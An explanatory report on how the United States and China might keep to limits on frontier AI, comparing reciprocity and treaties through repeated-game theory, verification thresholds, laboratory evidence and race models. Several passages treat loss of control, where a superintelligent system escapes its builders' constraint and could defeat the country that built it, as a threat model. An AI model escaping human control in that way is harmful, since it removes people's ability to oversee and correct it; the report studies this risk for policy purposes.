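# Keeping the United States and China to limits on frontier AI: reciprocity compared with treaties

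## What would the two states agree to, and what are the two ways to do it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the programmes that build them. Most of those programmes are in the United States and China. Private companies run them but depend on compute (chips, data centres and the power to run them), which governments can count, license and cut off. Several groups of researchers now want the two governments to limit what the programmes may do, mainly because they worry about superintelligence, an AI system that would greatly outperform people at almost every kind of mental work. The two governments have opened a dialogue on AI, but the dialogue does not itself limit the programmes. To set limits, each government would have to hold back its own developers without being sure that its main rival was doing the same.

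A state that builds frontier AI carelessly endangers other states as well as itself. The clearest case is loss of control, where people can no longer constrain what a very capable system does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this a public cost because it threatens both the country that built the system and its rival. Competition makes loss of control more likely, because testing a system and releasing it in stages take time, and a government that fears being second has a reason to skip both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds two older dangers of an arms race, that a state can lose it and that it can end in war.

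A government can see all this and still decide to build. Katzke and Futerman give an example in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), in which Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, holding back looks twice as dangerous as building. A government concerned only with its own survival would then build, exposing the rest of the world to the 10 per cent risk too.

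Within a country, a court can order a factory to stop poisoning a river. States have no such authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) connects anarchy with the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of how one state's efforts to protect itself lead others to arm. The states would all gain from mutual restraint, but nobody can enforce a promise of it. A limit on AI would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state prefers keeping it to breaking it, given how the other would respond.

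### From incident warnings to a full pause

The mildest proposal is that each side warn the other when something goes wrong with its AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that governments would first need to agree on what counts as an "AI incident", and then on which details to share and with whom. Neither side would have to open its systems to the other.

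Shared testing practice requires more of the two states, which would use common methods to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Some tests, such as those for false or biased content, are safe to share. Others are harder for rivals to share, because a technique that draws out a model's best performance during a test can also improve the model, and a test of its skill at cyberattacks may expose secrets about the defences.

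Safety standards would set out how developers must assess risk, how much risk is too much, and what happens when a model exceeds that level. Bucknall and colleagues judge such protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than testing, even though they look harder to agree because they constrain behaviour. Their reason is that a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. They base this judgment on the risk of leaks and misuse, however, and a standard strict enough to slow a leading developer would meet resistance on other grounds.

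A cap on training compute restricts development directly. Training a model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOP, and more operations generally mean a more capable model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. This cap is strict, and a looser one would ask much less of the two states. By the figures the paper cites, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could train either again under the agreement, although people could go on using existing models. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they get more capability out of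 the same compute. And it forbids anyone to keep chips equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

The most extreme limit would be a full pause. Semafor reported that the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to stop frontier research together for a time, under a proposal it calls Plan A. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) summarises the plan as a deal in 2029, a pause in 2035 when systems match top human experts, and a restart in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown", which would stretch development that might otherwise take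 a single year over perhaps a decade.

Other countries matter more as the limits get tighter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced limits elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the same point. They expect a coalition led by the two powers to draw in or hold back nearly everyone else. That assumption is hopeful but not absurd, given how much of the world's frontier development the two control.

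### Reciprocity, treaties and four properties of an agreement

States could try to keep any of these limits by reciprocity, without signing anything. Each side restrains itself for as long as the other does, and answers a breach in kind. Washington might announce that American companies will start no training run above a certain size as long as Chinese companies don't either, and let them resume if it learns that a Chinese company has started one. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this kind of promise a conditional commitment. Even a public statement would be a weak commitment, because a government that breaks its word loses credibility.

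Alternatively, the two states could write a treaty that makes the limit an obligation under international law and sets rules for inspection and penalties for breach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how a country might show that it is holding back, allows that an agreement between several countries may make possible stronger mechanisms than any of them could use alone.

People who say "a binding agreement" often mean one that is written, legally binding, verified and enforced. An agreement can have any one of these properties without the others.

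A written agreement gives both sides a shared text to cite in a dispute over a breach, but it need not oblige them to do anything. In 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which reaffirmed a shared intent about the design and use of AI. Bucknall and colleagues treat it as acknowledging common aims without any joint effort to act on them.

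A legally binding agreement creates a duty under international law, but a state can break it in secret. Verification gives each side evidence of whether the other is complying, and it does not require a treaty. Two governments could verify a limit by letting each other's inspectors into their data centres under an informal arrangement that is not legally binding and that either could end the next day.

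Enforcement means that a state loses something by breaching the agreement. Gan notes that even when monitoring reveals a state's secret advance, that state can still be better off than if it had complied. For this reason, an American assessment of START, the treaty that limited US and Soviet strategic nuclear arms, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises a similar worry that members might find it easier to defect suddenly from AI agreements that depend on verification alone.

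Reciprocity needs neither a written agreement nor legal force. Each side enforces the limits by ending its own restraint if the other breaches them. This requires some way of checking compliance, because a government cannot respond to a breach it has not noticed.

### The two-state game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to compare the two approaches. Each state either restrains its frontier programme or races, so each faces four possible outcomes. A state's payoff is T if it cheats by racing while its rival holds back, C if both hold back, P if both race, and S if it holds back while its rival races. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

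| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | C, C = 2.5, 2.5 | S, T = 0.6, 3.2 |
| **United States races** | T, S = 3.2, 0.6 | P, P = 1.0, 1.0 |

These numbers come from Gan (November 2026), who writes R for what is P here. They are only illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the underlying values and does not try to calibrate them. The formula behind them shows what a government would weigh. A state values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. If both states restrain themselves or both race, they share control equally, so each gets 2 from it. Catastrophe wipes out all of this value, and its probability is 10 per cent if neither state races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and restraint subtracts 0.2.

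| Outcome for one state | Chance of no catastrophe | Value if there is none | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: it races alone | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both restrain | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| P: both race | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: only the rival races | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Now suppose that the two governments choose once, at the same moment, and never deal with each other again. If China restrains, the United States gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by restraining. The United States does better by racing in both cases, by 0.7 and 0.4 respectively, and the same is true for China. So both race and each gets 1.0, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had restrained. A signed promise to restrain changes none of these figures unless a government loses something by breaking it.

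This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which T is greater than C and each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Its only Nash equilibrium is mutual racing, the one pair of choices where neither side would gain by switching alone. Repeating the game can change the result, because a state that cheats could lose its rival's future cooperation.

In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each state does better when both restrain themselves than when it races alone, so it races only if it expects its rival to race. *The Manhattan Trap* illustrates this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both states restrain themselves and one in which both race. Either government may race because it fears, perhaps mistakenly, that the other will.

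One disputed probability can determine whether the two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Gan assumes a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe when one state races alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 36 per cent, T falls from 3.2 to 2.4, just below C, and S falls to 0.44, so the same formula produces a trust dilemma.

Much of the argument over an AI race is about which payoffs the two states face. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because it carries severe risks for the winner as well. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because the winner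 may not get a large enough lead to dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is right in the strict sense, but with these payoffs racing still never does worse than restraint, and it does better if the rival races. For their case to hold, either racing alone has to pay less than mutual restraint, or restraint by one side has to make the other less likely to race, which they also argue.

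In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues derive several games from one model by varying how harmful a state believes uncontrolled superintelligence would be. When the perceived harm is low, both states race. At higher levels the outcome can depend on trust, and when the perceived harm is high enough, both pause. They also find a case missing from the symmetrical table, in which the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance of overtaking the leader.

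### Three views of what can hold

Some writers think reciprocity can be enough. If the race is a trust dilemma, neither state wants to cheat a rival that is holding back, but they lack confidence in each other. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a credible promise by one state to hold back if the other does would be enough to persuade the other to join.

Others think the limits will hold only under a verified treaty. Scher and colleagues argue that because the two governments trust each other so little, each must be able to satisfy itself that the other is complying, through chip tracking, inspections and a standing body to run them. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

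The most pessimistic view is that neither a promise nor a treaty can hold, because the gain from getting ahead is so large that each state will break either one. Roussel and colleagues, who reject this view, report a version from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

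## When does repetition alone keep rivals cooperating?

The two-state game ends in mutual racing because the two governments choose only once. AI programmes run for years, and each government could revisit its choice whenever a new model appears or it learns more about the other side. Game theorists call the influence of later periods on today's choice the shadow of the future. How strong that influence must be to sustain cooperation depends on what a state gains by cheating, and on how quickly and reliably the other side notices.

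### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose both governments play grim trigger, meaning each cooperates until it observes a breach and then never cooperates again. No strategy in this game punishes cheating more harshly, so if grim trigger can't deter it, no milder strategy can.

The calculation uses a discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state puts on the next period relative to this one. A payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes next period and δ² if it comes the period after that. A payoff of 1 in every period from now on is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

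A state that keeps to the limit gets C in every period, worth C/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T once and then P in every later period, because its rival has gone back to racing for good. Restraint pays at least as well if

C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − C, and so

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With Gan's payoffs of 3.2 for T, 2.5 for C and 1.0 for P, the right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. (This threshold and all later figures based on those payoffs were calculated for this report and are not published estimates.) A government would only have to care about the next period about a third as much as this one. If δ is 0.9, restraint is much better than cheating, because a government that cheats gains 0.7 once and then loses 1.5 in every later period, a loss worth 13.5 today. In a trust dilemma,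 T − C is negative, so the condition holds for any δ.

This test is harder to pass than it looks, because δ depends on both a government's impatience and the chance that the game continues. A government that discounts next year by 5 per cent and sees a 10 per cent chance that the contest will be over by then has a δ of about 0.86. If a breakout ended the contest outright, there would be no later periods in which to punish it, and the formula would not apply.

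A known end date can also undermine cooperation. If both states know that their dealings end in a particular year, neither risks later punishment for racing in that year. Both can foresee this, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter racing in the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so in theory cooperation never begins. This result is fragile, however, because cooperation can survive if the two sides aren't sure which year will be the last.

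### What the folk theorem leaves open

The grim-trigger condition is one case of a broader result, which is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In the endlessly repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs as an equilibrium, provided that some mix of the game's four outcomes produces those payoffs and each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the running example, a state can guarantee itself 1.0 by racing, so any feasible deal that gives both states more than 1.0 qualifies.

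One such deal is permanent mutual restraint, which gives each side 2.5 per period. In another, the United States restrains itself in every period while China races in one period out of four, so the United States averages about 2.0 and China about 2.7. If both sides are patient enough, the threat of permanent racing can also sustain this lopsided deal.

Racing for ever also remains an equilibrium, however patient the two states are. If each expects the other to race in every period regardless, neither gains by holding back alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, recall that the economist Jean Tirole called the abundance of equilibria in such games "an embarrassment of riches". The theorem shows that repetition makes restraint possible, but it gives no reason to think that restraint is likely or that two governments already racing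 would stop.

### When a breach comes to light late, or not at all

Grim trigger as set out above assumes that each state sees a breach as soon as the period ends. Suppose instead that the rival finds out, and responds, only after k periods. The cheat collects T in each of those k periods, which is worth T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ), and P in every period after them, which is worth δᵏP/(1 − δ). Setting the total against C/(1 − δ) and rearranging as before gives

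δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

When k is 1, this is the original condition. At a δ of 0.9, the threshold of 0.318 falls between δ¹⁰ (0.349) and δ¹¹ (0.314), so the threat of racing would deter cheating even if every breach stayed hidden for ten periods, but not for eleven.

The political scientist Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a condition of the same form for states that can act at any moment instead of in fixed periods. In terms of T, C and P, it is

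e^(−rΔ) ≥ (T − C)/(T − P),

where r is the rate at which a state discounts the future and Δ is the time before its rival can detect a breach and respond. Only the product of r and Δ matters, so halving the time to detection does exactly as much for deterrence as halving a government's impatience. If a government values next year at 90 per cent of this one, Gan's payoffs allow a lag of almost eleven years. If it values next year at only half of this one, they allow about twenty months.

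Inspectors may also miss a breach altogether. Suppose they catch each period of cheating with probability q. By cheating for one period, a state gains T − C. If the inspectors catch it, it loses C − P in every later period, which is worth δ(C − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating stops paying when q times that loss is at least as large as the gain, or

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C)/(δ(C − P)).

At a δ of 0.9, q must be at least 0.07/1.35, or about 0.05. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat in successive periods, because it faces the same calculation in each one. The table applies both formulas to Gan's payoffs.

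| Discount factor δ | Longest delay that still deters (periods) | Lowest chance of detection per period that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 22 | 2.5% |

Inspectors can deter cheating with only a 5 per cent chance of catching a cheat in each period, even though they would take about 19 periods on average, nearly twice the longest fixed delay that would still deter. Random detection works better than a fixed delay because it might come in the first period, when the punishment would be discounted least. The 5 per cent figure assumes that the punishment lasts for ever and that the cheat is no stronger after years of undetected racing than it was at the start. For advanced AI, the second assumption is the shakier one.

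### False alarms and forgiveness

In the example so far, inspectors sometimes miss breaches but never report one that didn't happen. Now suppose they raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods. Under grim trigger, the first false alarm ends cooperation for good, and it has a 40 per cent chance of coming within ten periods.

The states can't fix this by ignoring doubtful evidence. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed why, with a model of companies that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each company sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand was weak. If the companies always blamed weak demand, each could overproduce without being punished. To preserve the incentive to restrict output, they have to go back to competing for a while after a sufficiently low price, even though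 each can work out that the threat of a price war had kept everyone from cheating.

The companies then return to cooperation, since a permanent price war would sacrifice more profit than deterrence requires. Temporary punishment is also better in the running example. Suppose δ is 0.9, a breach sets off an alarm half the time, and an honest period does so 5 per cent of the time. A single period of racing after each alarm would be too short to deter cheating. If each alarm instead starts two periods of racing before both states return to restraint, neither state gains by cheating and each averages about 2.4 per period. Grim trigger would also deter cheating, but the average would fall to about 2.0.

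Tit for tat is a simple rule for this kind of limited response. A state starts by cooperating and then does whatever its rival did in the previous period. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the rule famous around 1980 through two computer tournaments to which people submitted strategies. Fourteen people entered the first and 62 the second, and tit for tat won both.

Strict tit for tat works badly when a state breaks the limits by mistake. Suppose an American company exceeds an agreed cap without its government's knowledge. In the next period China races in response, while the United States copies China's earlier restraint. The period after that, they swap roles. They keep alternating, averaging 1.9 each instead of 2.5, until another mistake either restores mutual restraint or leads both to race. Over a long enough run, two states that play this strategy and occasionally make mistakes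 spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, however rare the mistakes are, and average about 1.8 each.

Generous tit for tat breaks the cycle of retaliation by letting some breaches go unanswered. Sooner or later one side forgives, and both return to restraint. Too much forgiveness would invite cheating, but the limit is surprisingly high. At a δ of 0.9, if China saw every American breach and ignored just over half of them at random, the United States would still lose by cheating.

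Under contrite tit for tat, a state that breaks the limits by mistake accepts one period of punishment without retaliating, and then both sides resume cooperating. This is quicker than waiting for the other side to forgive, and a deliberate cheat gains less from it. It works only if the state at fault knows that it was at fault. If Chinese analysts misread a satellite image and conclude that an American data centre has broken the cap, China may retaliate by racing. Washington would see this as unprovoked and have nothing to be contrite about. Generosity covers that case too, so it suits a relationship in which most errors come from bad information about the other side.

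Rivals also have to decide how much evidence counts as a breach. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem. In its game, the players agree to randomise their actions in set proportions, and each can see what the others do but not whether they are really using those proportions. Each player keeps testing whether the record fits the agreement and switches to permanent punishment when the evidence against it is strong enough. This can sustain cooperation among patient players. One version of the test checks the whole record after every round and keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen level, but it only covers a cheat who departs from the agreement in the same way every round. The other version tests the record in separate blocks and deters every pattern of cheating, including short bursts, but it gives no overall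 guarantee against false punishment.

Two governments would face a harder version of this choice, because they often couldn't see each other's actions clearly. Their preferences would also differ. A government that mainly feared a breakout would want the test that catches every pattern, while one that mainly feared losing a good agreement to a mistake would want the limit on false alarms.

### What people do in the laboratory

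Economists have tested much of this theory on volunteers playing for money. In a typical experiment, two people play the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round a random draw decides whether they play another. The probability of another round serves as δ. When a game ends, each person starts a new one with a different partner, so people gain experience.

In a 2018 survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pool data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Two-thirds of the choices come from experiments that one or both of them helped to run, but they report the same main results without those data. They divide the experiments by whether δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium (the grim-trigger condition). The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the first round.

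| | δ too low for cooperation | δ high enough |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh game | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth game | 17% | 53% |

The condition is good at predicting when cooperation will fail. In experiments where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, most people learned to stop cooperating. Where it could be, only about half cooperated, and results varied enormously between experiments. In one with a δ of 0.875 and a small reward for cheating, 86 per cent cooperated in the seventh game, but in others that also met the condition, hardly anyone did.

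Part of the explanation is that the grim-trigger formula leaves out S, the payoff from holding back while the rival races. S matters to anyone who is unsure that the other player will cooperate. With Gan's payoffs and a δ of 0.35, restraint is an equilibrium, but a state would need to be about 79 per cent confident that its rival was playing grim trigger and not simply racing for restraint to be the better choice. The required confidence falls to 33 per cent at a δ of 0.5 and to 3 per cent at 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation rates follow this sort of measure much more closely than the equilibrium condition, and that most people cooperate only when the required confidence is low.

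By that standard the running example, at a δ of 0.9, is very favourable to restraint. In the survey's statistical estimates for payoffs broadly similar to the example's, raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9 lifts predicted cooperation from 20 to 81 per cent among people on their fifteenth game. Among people on their first game, it rises only from 49 to 62 per cent. Washington and Beijing won't get to practise against other superpowers beforehand, so the much less encouraging first-game figures are probably the better guide.

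The experiments support the idea that rivals can cooperate without liking each other. Dal Bó and Fréchette find no robust link between altruism and cooperation in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium. In one experiment, most players said their motive was to earn the most points in the long run. Most people's choices fit one of three simple strategies: always cheating, grim trigger or tit for tat. The last two punish breaches, so those who cooperated were generally punishing breaches too.

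People also respond to whether the game has a known end, as the theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length and the same expected number of rounds, and found significantly more cooperation when the end was random. A later experiment in which people contributed to a shared fund did not find higher contributions when the end was random, so the effect may depend on the game.

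Imperfect information does less damage to cooperation than one might expect. In a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, most versions of the game had a one-in-eight chance of reversing each player's choice. Both players saw only the result, so they couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate breach. Cooperation was still about as common as the survey's estimates would predict for the same payoffs with perfect information. People were more lenient about apparent breaches when choices might be reversed. Grim trigger accounted for 5 per cent of strategies in those games, compared with 12 per cent when choices went through as intended. Without being told to be generous, more people waited for two or three bad results before punishing, or went back to cooperating after a spell of punishment.

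Cooperation held up less well in other experiments. In one, two people chose how much effort to put into a joint project and saw only whether it had succeeded. Many began by cooperating, but far fewer pairs were still doing so in the last round. In another, cooperation fell as the experimenters added noise to the signal. In all of these experiments, both players saw the same signal, as Green and Porter's companies all see the same price, so each knew what the other had seen. American and Chinese intelligence services each collect their own evidence and hide much of it, so one government may start punishing the other without the other knowing why.

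### Cooperation without a central authority

The case for relying on reciprocity between states took shape in the 1980s. Axelrod and Keohane (1985) argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* that because states mostly deal with each other repeatedly, they are more likely to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas than many scholars of international relations had thought. Those scholars had argued that such dilemmas were common in world politics and that states, with no government above them, would usually fail to cooperate in them. For example, the unspoken threat "if you shoot down our spy satellites, we will shoot down yours" might protect both sides' satellites without any treaty.

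Axelrod's best-known example comes from the trenches of the First World War, where opposing units that faced each other for long periods often avoided killing each other, against their commanders' orders. They had signed no agreement, but each unit could see what the other did and could shoot back the next day.

*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* explains much of the cooperation and conflict between states by how far their interests overlap, how much their expected future dealings matter to them (the "shadow of the future"), and how many players there are. The small number of players favors an AI agreement led by two powers. The article also argues that the success of reciprocity depends on how the states' dealings on different issues are linked and on the institutions within which they negotiate. Linkage could help because a state with no good way to answer a breach on AI might retaliate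 over trade, but a trade dispute could also lead one side to abandon its restraint on AI.

Institutions matter even when they can't punish anyone, because they can bring states together regularly, pass information between them and settle in advance what counts as a breach. A common definition of a breach matters for AI because two governments might each believe they were playing tit for tat while counting different things as racing. Reciprocity may therefore need some written rules to work well, although they don't have to be legally binding.

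### Why a long future can delay agreement

Fearon accepts that a long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to keep, but argues that it can also make one harder to reach. Two states have to agree on terms before they can reciprocate. Under the folk theorem many deals could hold, and the two sides will rank them differently. The leader would prefer a cap that froze both AI programmes where they stood, preserving its advantage, while the other side would prefer a cap high enough to let it catch up. Both states might prefer either deal to racing and still fail to agree for years.

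In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under that deal. The bargaining is a war of attrition in which each state is worse off without an agreement but waits for the other to give in. If the states expect the agreement to last, better terms are worth a longer wait because their benefits last longer too. A patient state also minds waiting less. In the equilibria where the states don't settle at once, the expected delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate.

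In one of Fearon's examples, the gain over having no agreement is 20 per cent larger for the state that gets the better deal, and both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average delay is one year. If the discount rate were 2 per cent, the same formula would give an average delay of five years and about an 18 per cent chance of agreement within a year.

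The terms also affect whether the deal will last, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. If a deal gave the United States 2.0 a period instead of 2.5, with Gan's other payoffs unchanged, the lowest discount factor at which Washington would keep to it would rise from 0.32 to 0.55. Hard bargaining can therefore make an agreement more fragile as well as delay it.

The model is less general than the idea behind it. It allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise. Fearon acknowledges that when states can make any offer and know how much the other side needs a deal, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Delay can return when each state is unsure of the other's need, because holding out is a way to prove that it can wait. But delay doesn't return in every such model, and Fearon predicts long standoffs only in some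 cases. It seems safest to treat delay as a real risk of patience, but not a general rule.

The early Cold War offers some support for the idea that rivals who expect a long future together may hold out for better terms. American and Soviet leaders both expected to face each other for decades, which on the 1980s theory should have helped them limit their arsenals, but they built them up instead. Part of the reason was that Moscow refused inspections on its territory and Washington said it could not trust limits without them. But Fearon also points to a memo from June 1955 in which the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles thought this gave the United States great bargaining power, which it should not give up for little in return. On Fearon's reading, Dulles knew the arms race was costly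 but wanted to wait until the Soviet Union had to settle on American terms.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concludes instead that most American officials in the same period preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached. If Evangelista is right, patience didn't delay a deal, because no deal was possible. Dulles's memo fits Fearon's account better, but one official's memo doesn't show what a whole government wanted. The same doubt would arise in AI talks today. If a government refused a limit because it expected its rival to run short of chips or money first, outsiders would find it hard to tell that government from one that wanted no limit at all.

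## Does a race for advanced AI leave room for repetition to work?

Once two rivals have a deal, the threat of renewed racing keeps them to it. The threat works only if the payoffs stay roughly the same from one period to the next, and if the state that kept its word can still race hard enough to leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. A race for advanced AI could undermine both conditions. The payoffs depend on how much safety each side gives up to win, and the winner might get so far ahead that the loser's response no longer matters.

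### How racing trades safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

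A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level, μ/(en) for n teams, up to the maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it, and its safety level is the gap between them divided by e. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

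| | Capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

As expected, enmity makes the race more dangerous and skill makes it less so. Surprisingly, ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell when a risk is worth taking. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous too. With five teams instead of two, the 0 per cent in the top row becomes 60 per cent. Both countries have several frontier developers, so either government could lower the danger somewhat by stopping its own companies from racing each other, even without a deal with its rival.

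In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a parameter m called decisiveness. If two states' scores differ by 0.2, the one ahead wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 88 per cent when m is 10. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

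Whether openness makes the race safer also depends on decisiveness. When luck plays a large part, public information makes the race safer than private information does, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks. When small leads decide the race, openness makes it more dangerous, because two states that can see they are level both cut corners. In one set of simulations with high enmity, openness switched from helping to hurting when decisiveness (m) reached about 6.

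The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can rise during a project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long a bomb would take to build. It spent far more on building one and later held the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still feared a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same path, the American and Chinese governments will become more secretive and less careful as the goal gets clearer.

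Two Cold War cases fit what the model implies about information. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built them fast. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented some of that buildup. But when the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 that it was narrowly behind in satellites, it rushed to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, and a few chosen cases can't test the theory.

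They also find that both sides take less care if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI better than the basic model does, because two states racing to superintelligence would train and test many dangerous systems before either won.

Both models describe a single race with no later rounds, so they can't show whether the threat of racing would restrain anyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that where agreements are possible, information can help, because each state can make its restraint depend on what the other does. But reciprocity requires the two sides to watch each other closely, and if it breaks down when they are level and small leads are decisive, what they have learned may make the race that follows more dangerous.

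### Is winning bad enough to make this a trust dilemma?

In the race models, each state still wants to win. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a well-informed government would not want to win, even if its rival were holding back. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The paper argues that if both assumptions are true, winning is extremely dangerous.

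A rival that saw the project coming would have reason to sabotage or attack it before it was finished, because the rival's nuclear deterrent might not survive the finished system. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. An advantage that large probably requires AI to improve very fast near the end, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own courts, legislature and army. An American victory might therefore end American democracy, which many supporters of racing say they want to protect.

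If these dangers push T below C, the race is a trust dilemma, and each state should restrain itself as long as it is confident enough that the other is doing so. *The Manhattan Trap* describes this critical probability in words. In terms of the four payoffs, restraint is the better choice when the probability p that the rival is restraining itself satisfies

p > (P − S)/((C − T) + (P − S)).

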